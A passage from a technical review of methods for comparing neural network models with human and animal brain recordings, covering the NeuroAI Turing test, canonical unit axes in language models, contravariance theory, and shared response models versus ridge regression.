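None of this settles how well a model has to do. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should pass when it is no farther from brains than brains are from one another. They apply this both to behaviour and to internal activity. For internal activity, the test works as follows:

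1. Choose a measure of distance between two sets of responses. Feather and colleagues leave the choice open but recommend the strictest transform class that suits the question.
2. Calculate the distance between every two brains, and between the model and every brain, correcting both for noise.
3. Compare the two sets of distances with a statistical test. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

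By this standard, vision models have reached about 90 per cent of the between-animal level in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, but fall far short in a frontal area. Feather and colleagues list language among the domains where models have not yet reached the level of another brain.

Leaving the choice of measure open is meant to answer a common objection to benchmarks, that researchers will optimise the score and lose sight of what it should measure. Feather and colleagues argue that nobody can tune a model to a test with no fixed measure. They add that scores on existing measures have levelled off or fallen, which would be unexpected if those measures were easy to exploit. But an open choice also lets researchers pick a lenient measure after seeing the results, though a well-estimated transform class would remove most of that freedom.

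Critics also worry that the test is too easy, because poor recordings make brains look different from one another, and a mediocre model can then seem as close to a brain as another brain is. Feather and colleagues answer that this is a fault of the data, which researchers can detect by checking whether the agreement between brains keeps rising as they add neurons, stimuli or repetitions. Their answer does not address the statistical problem of having few brains. With three brains, there are three distances between brains and three between the model and a brain. Even if all three of the model's distances are larger than every distance between brains, a two-sided rank test gives *p* = 0.1, so it could never reject a model at the 5 per cent level. Only the requirement that the model's distances should not be systematically larger could then rule a model out. A better rule would require researchers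 to show that the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

The opposite worry is that no model could pass the test where brains differ in complicated ways. Feather and colleagues point to the visual areas where models have come close to passing, and suggest that better models are most needed where gaps remain.

A model can also be closer to people than they are to one another. In the earlier example, the common response made up 0.20 of the variance and the personal response 0.15. With all noise removed, two listeners would correlate at 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 0.57, while a perfect model of the common response would correlate with each of them at √0.57, or 0.76. Feather and colleagues recognise this possibility and say such a model is like an average brain. It would be ideal for studying what people share, but it would fail their definition, taken literally, because its distances from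 people do not come from the same distribution as the distances between people.

A single distance can also hide which responses a model gets right. Jia objects to relying on prediction scores for language models, and Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, offer a more detailed comparison for vision. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who had seen the same 515 pictures. They split each person's repeated recordings in half and found the response patterns that one half could predict in the other. They then measured how much of each pattern they could recover from another person's brain responses or from a network. From other people's responses, they recovered 96 per cent of the most reproducible pattern and, in a weighted average, 87 per cent of the first ten. Some trained and untrained networks predicted the responses about equally well but recovered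 different patterns. Comparing networks with another person pattern by pattern can therefore reveal a mismatch that an accuracy threshold would miss.

### Canonical axes in language models

Ridge regression takes no account of which unit in a model does what. If *X* holds the embeddings, *w* the weights and *Q* a rotation, then

(*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*w*) = *Xw*

Rotating the embeddings turns every unit into a mixture of all the units, but rotating the weights to match gives exactly the same predictions. The penalty on large weights also stays the same, because a rotation preserves the sum of their squares. Ridge regression therefore cannot show whether single units in a language model correspond to single voxels.

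de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for such a correspondence in November 2026. An axis, meaning the dimension that one unit represents, is canonical if it recurs in other systems and is not an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The team used 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters and the familiar recordings of people reading 384 and 243 sentences. For each voxel in the language network, they found the single unit that correlated with it most strongly, in either direction, and tested this pair on passages they had held out. They then did the same after rotating the embeddings at random.

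Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17 per cent) for the 384 sentences and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27 per cent) for the 243 sentences. All 12 models did worse after rotation in both experiments. But with all language voxels included, a rotation chosen to maximise the match raised the correlation above that of the original units, from 0.044 to 0.057 in the larger experiment and from 0.047 to 0.067 in the smaller one. The team therefore calls the axes partially canonical.

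The correlations are tiny partly because each prediction uses one unit and partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable fifth of the voxels, which the main analysis used, recordings from two sessions with the same person correlated at only about 0.09 and 0.13. The agreement among 12 models is impressive, but all of them were compared with the same nine readers, so it does not show how well the result would hold in other people. The result also depends somewhat on the method. When the team counted only positive correlations as matches, the difference for the 243 sentences became marginal, which they attribute to a peculiarity of GPT-2 XL's later layers.

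The models' units also matched one another better before rotation (0.27) than after it (0.25). In pairs of Pythia models trained from different starting points, this advantage was close to zero at first and grew during training, so the models' design is not its main cause.

Canonical axes are easier to find in sensory systems. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that axes are consistent between individuals, between networks, and between individuals and networks. De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes in sensory systems also come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do.

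For language, then, unrestricted linear maps are too permissive. Scrambling a model's units with a rotation would destroy a small but real resemblance to the brain without changing the model's ridge score. Unit matching is too strict, because the success of the best rotation shows that much of what models and brains share is not aligned with single units. A set of maps that allows some mixtures of units and forbids others would fit both findings. Thobani and colleagues suggest such a set for vision but have not yet estimated it.

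Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice between these methods is "a bit moot". They consider two networks whose responses match up to a linear map in two successive layers. They prove that the share of units in the first of these layers that match one to one, apart from their scale, is at least

*m* ÷ *d*

where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number that the task forces it to use. If a task requires 600 of 800 units, at least 75 per cent must match. The proof rests on the problem in the softplus example: unless the units line up, the activation function spoils the linear relation between the networks. For networks without redundant units, Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, apart from rare exceptions, a match in the last layer spreads back through the earlier ones.

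Applying the theorems to brains requires assuming that the brain and the model solve the same hard task and that both have few redundant units. A person following a story and a network predicting its next word may not be doing the same task, and finding out whether they are is a large part of the reason to compare them. Yamins and Nayebi themselves call for tests of whether brains have redundant units.

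The theory also does not account for the language result. De Varda and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running total to which each part of a transformer adds its output. No activation function acts on the stream's individual units, so Yamins and Nayebi expected no canonical axes there. One possible cause of the axes is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. If so, some canonical axes may come from how engineers train networks rather than from the difficulty of the task.

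### SRM and ridge regression as hypotheses about listeners

Thobani and colleagues estimated the transform class for visual areas. de Varda and colleagues compared models with readers but not readers with one another, so the transform class for language remains unknown. Existing alignment methods can serve as hypotheses about what that class is.

Ridge regression can use any weighted sum of one listener's voxels to predict another's. SRM is a stricter hypothesis because it allows only the weighted sums that can be written as a pair of orthonormal maps, *W*ᵢ*W*ⱼᵀ. It implies that listeners share only *k* dimensions and that the relative scale of these dimensions is the same in every listener's brain. SRM also maps in both directions, since transposing the translation from one listener to another gives the translation back. Ridge regression fits the two directions separately, so they may not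 agree.

Suppose that one listener's voxels contain *s*₁ and *s*₂, while another's contain *s*₁ and (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. With *k* = 2 and no noise, the first listener's voxels predict the second's as follows:

| Maps allowed | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One voxel for each voxel | 0.85 |
| SRM's orthonormal maps | 0.92 |
| Any weighted sums | 1 |

SRM falls short because the second listener's voxels correlate with each other at 0.71, and an orthonormal map between two-voxel brains cannot turn uncorrelated signals into correlated ones. If real listeners differ in this way, SRM is too restrictive. But if SRM predicts new responses as well as ridge regression, then ridge regression's extra freedom is unnecessary and SRM is the better estimate.

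Haxby and colleagues reported a small improvement with slightly relaxed maps, which hints that orthonormal maps are too strict, but the improvement did not come from a test of two-way prediction during language comprehension. A proper test would fit both kinds of map to responses to part of a long story, predict responses to the rest in both directions, and check which method tells brain areas apart. It would need a lot of data per listener, because with short recordings SRM could do better just because it fits less noise.

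The last step may also be harder for language than for vision. Instead of the visual hierarchy, researchers could order areas by how much context they need, from early auditory cortex to the medial prefrontal cortex. But areas within the language network may be harder to distinguish, since de Varda and colleagues note evidence that the whole network supports both word meanings and grammar.

Language models would probably do much worse in two-way comparisons than in the usual one-way test. Paris and Finn needed only about 20 dimensions of an embedding for the podcast, which suggests that the recordings would fail to predict most of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions. To tell whether the brain lacks those dimensions or the electrodes just don't detect them, researchers would need to know how much of one listener's activity another listener's recordings fail to predict.
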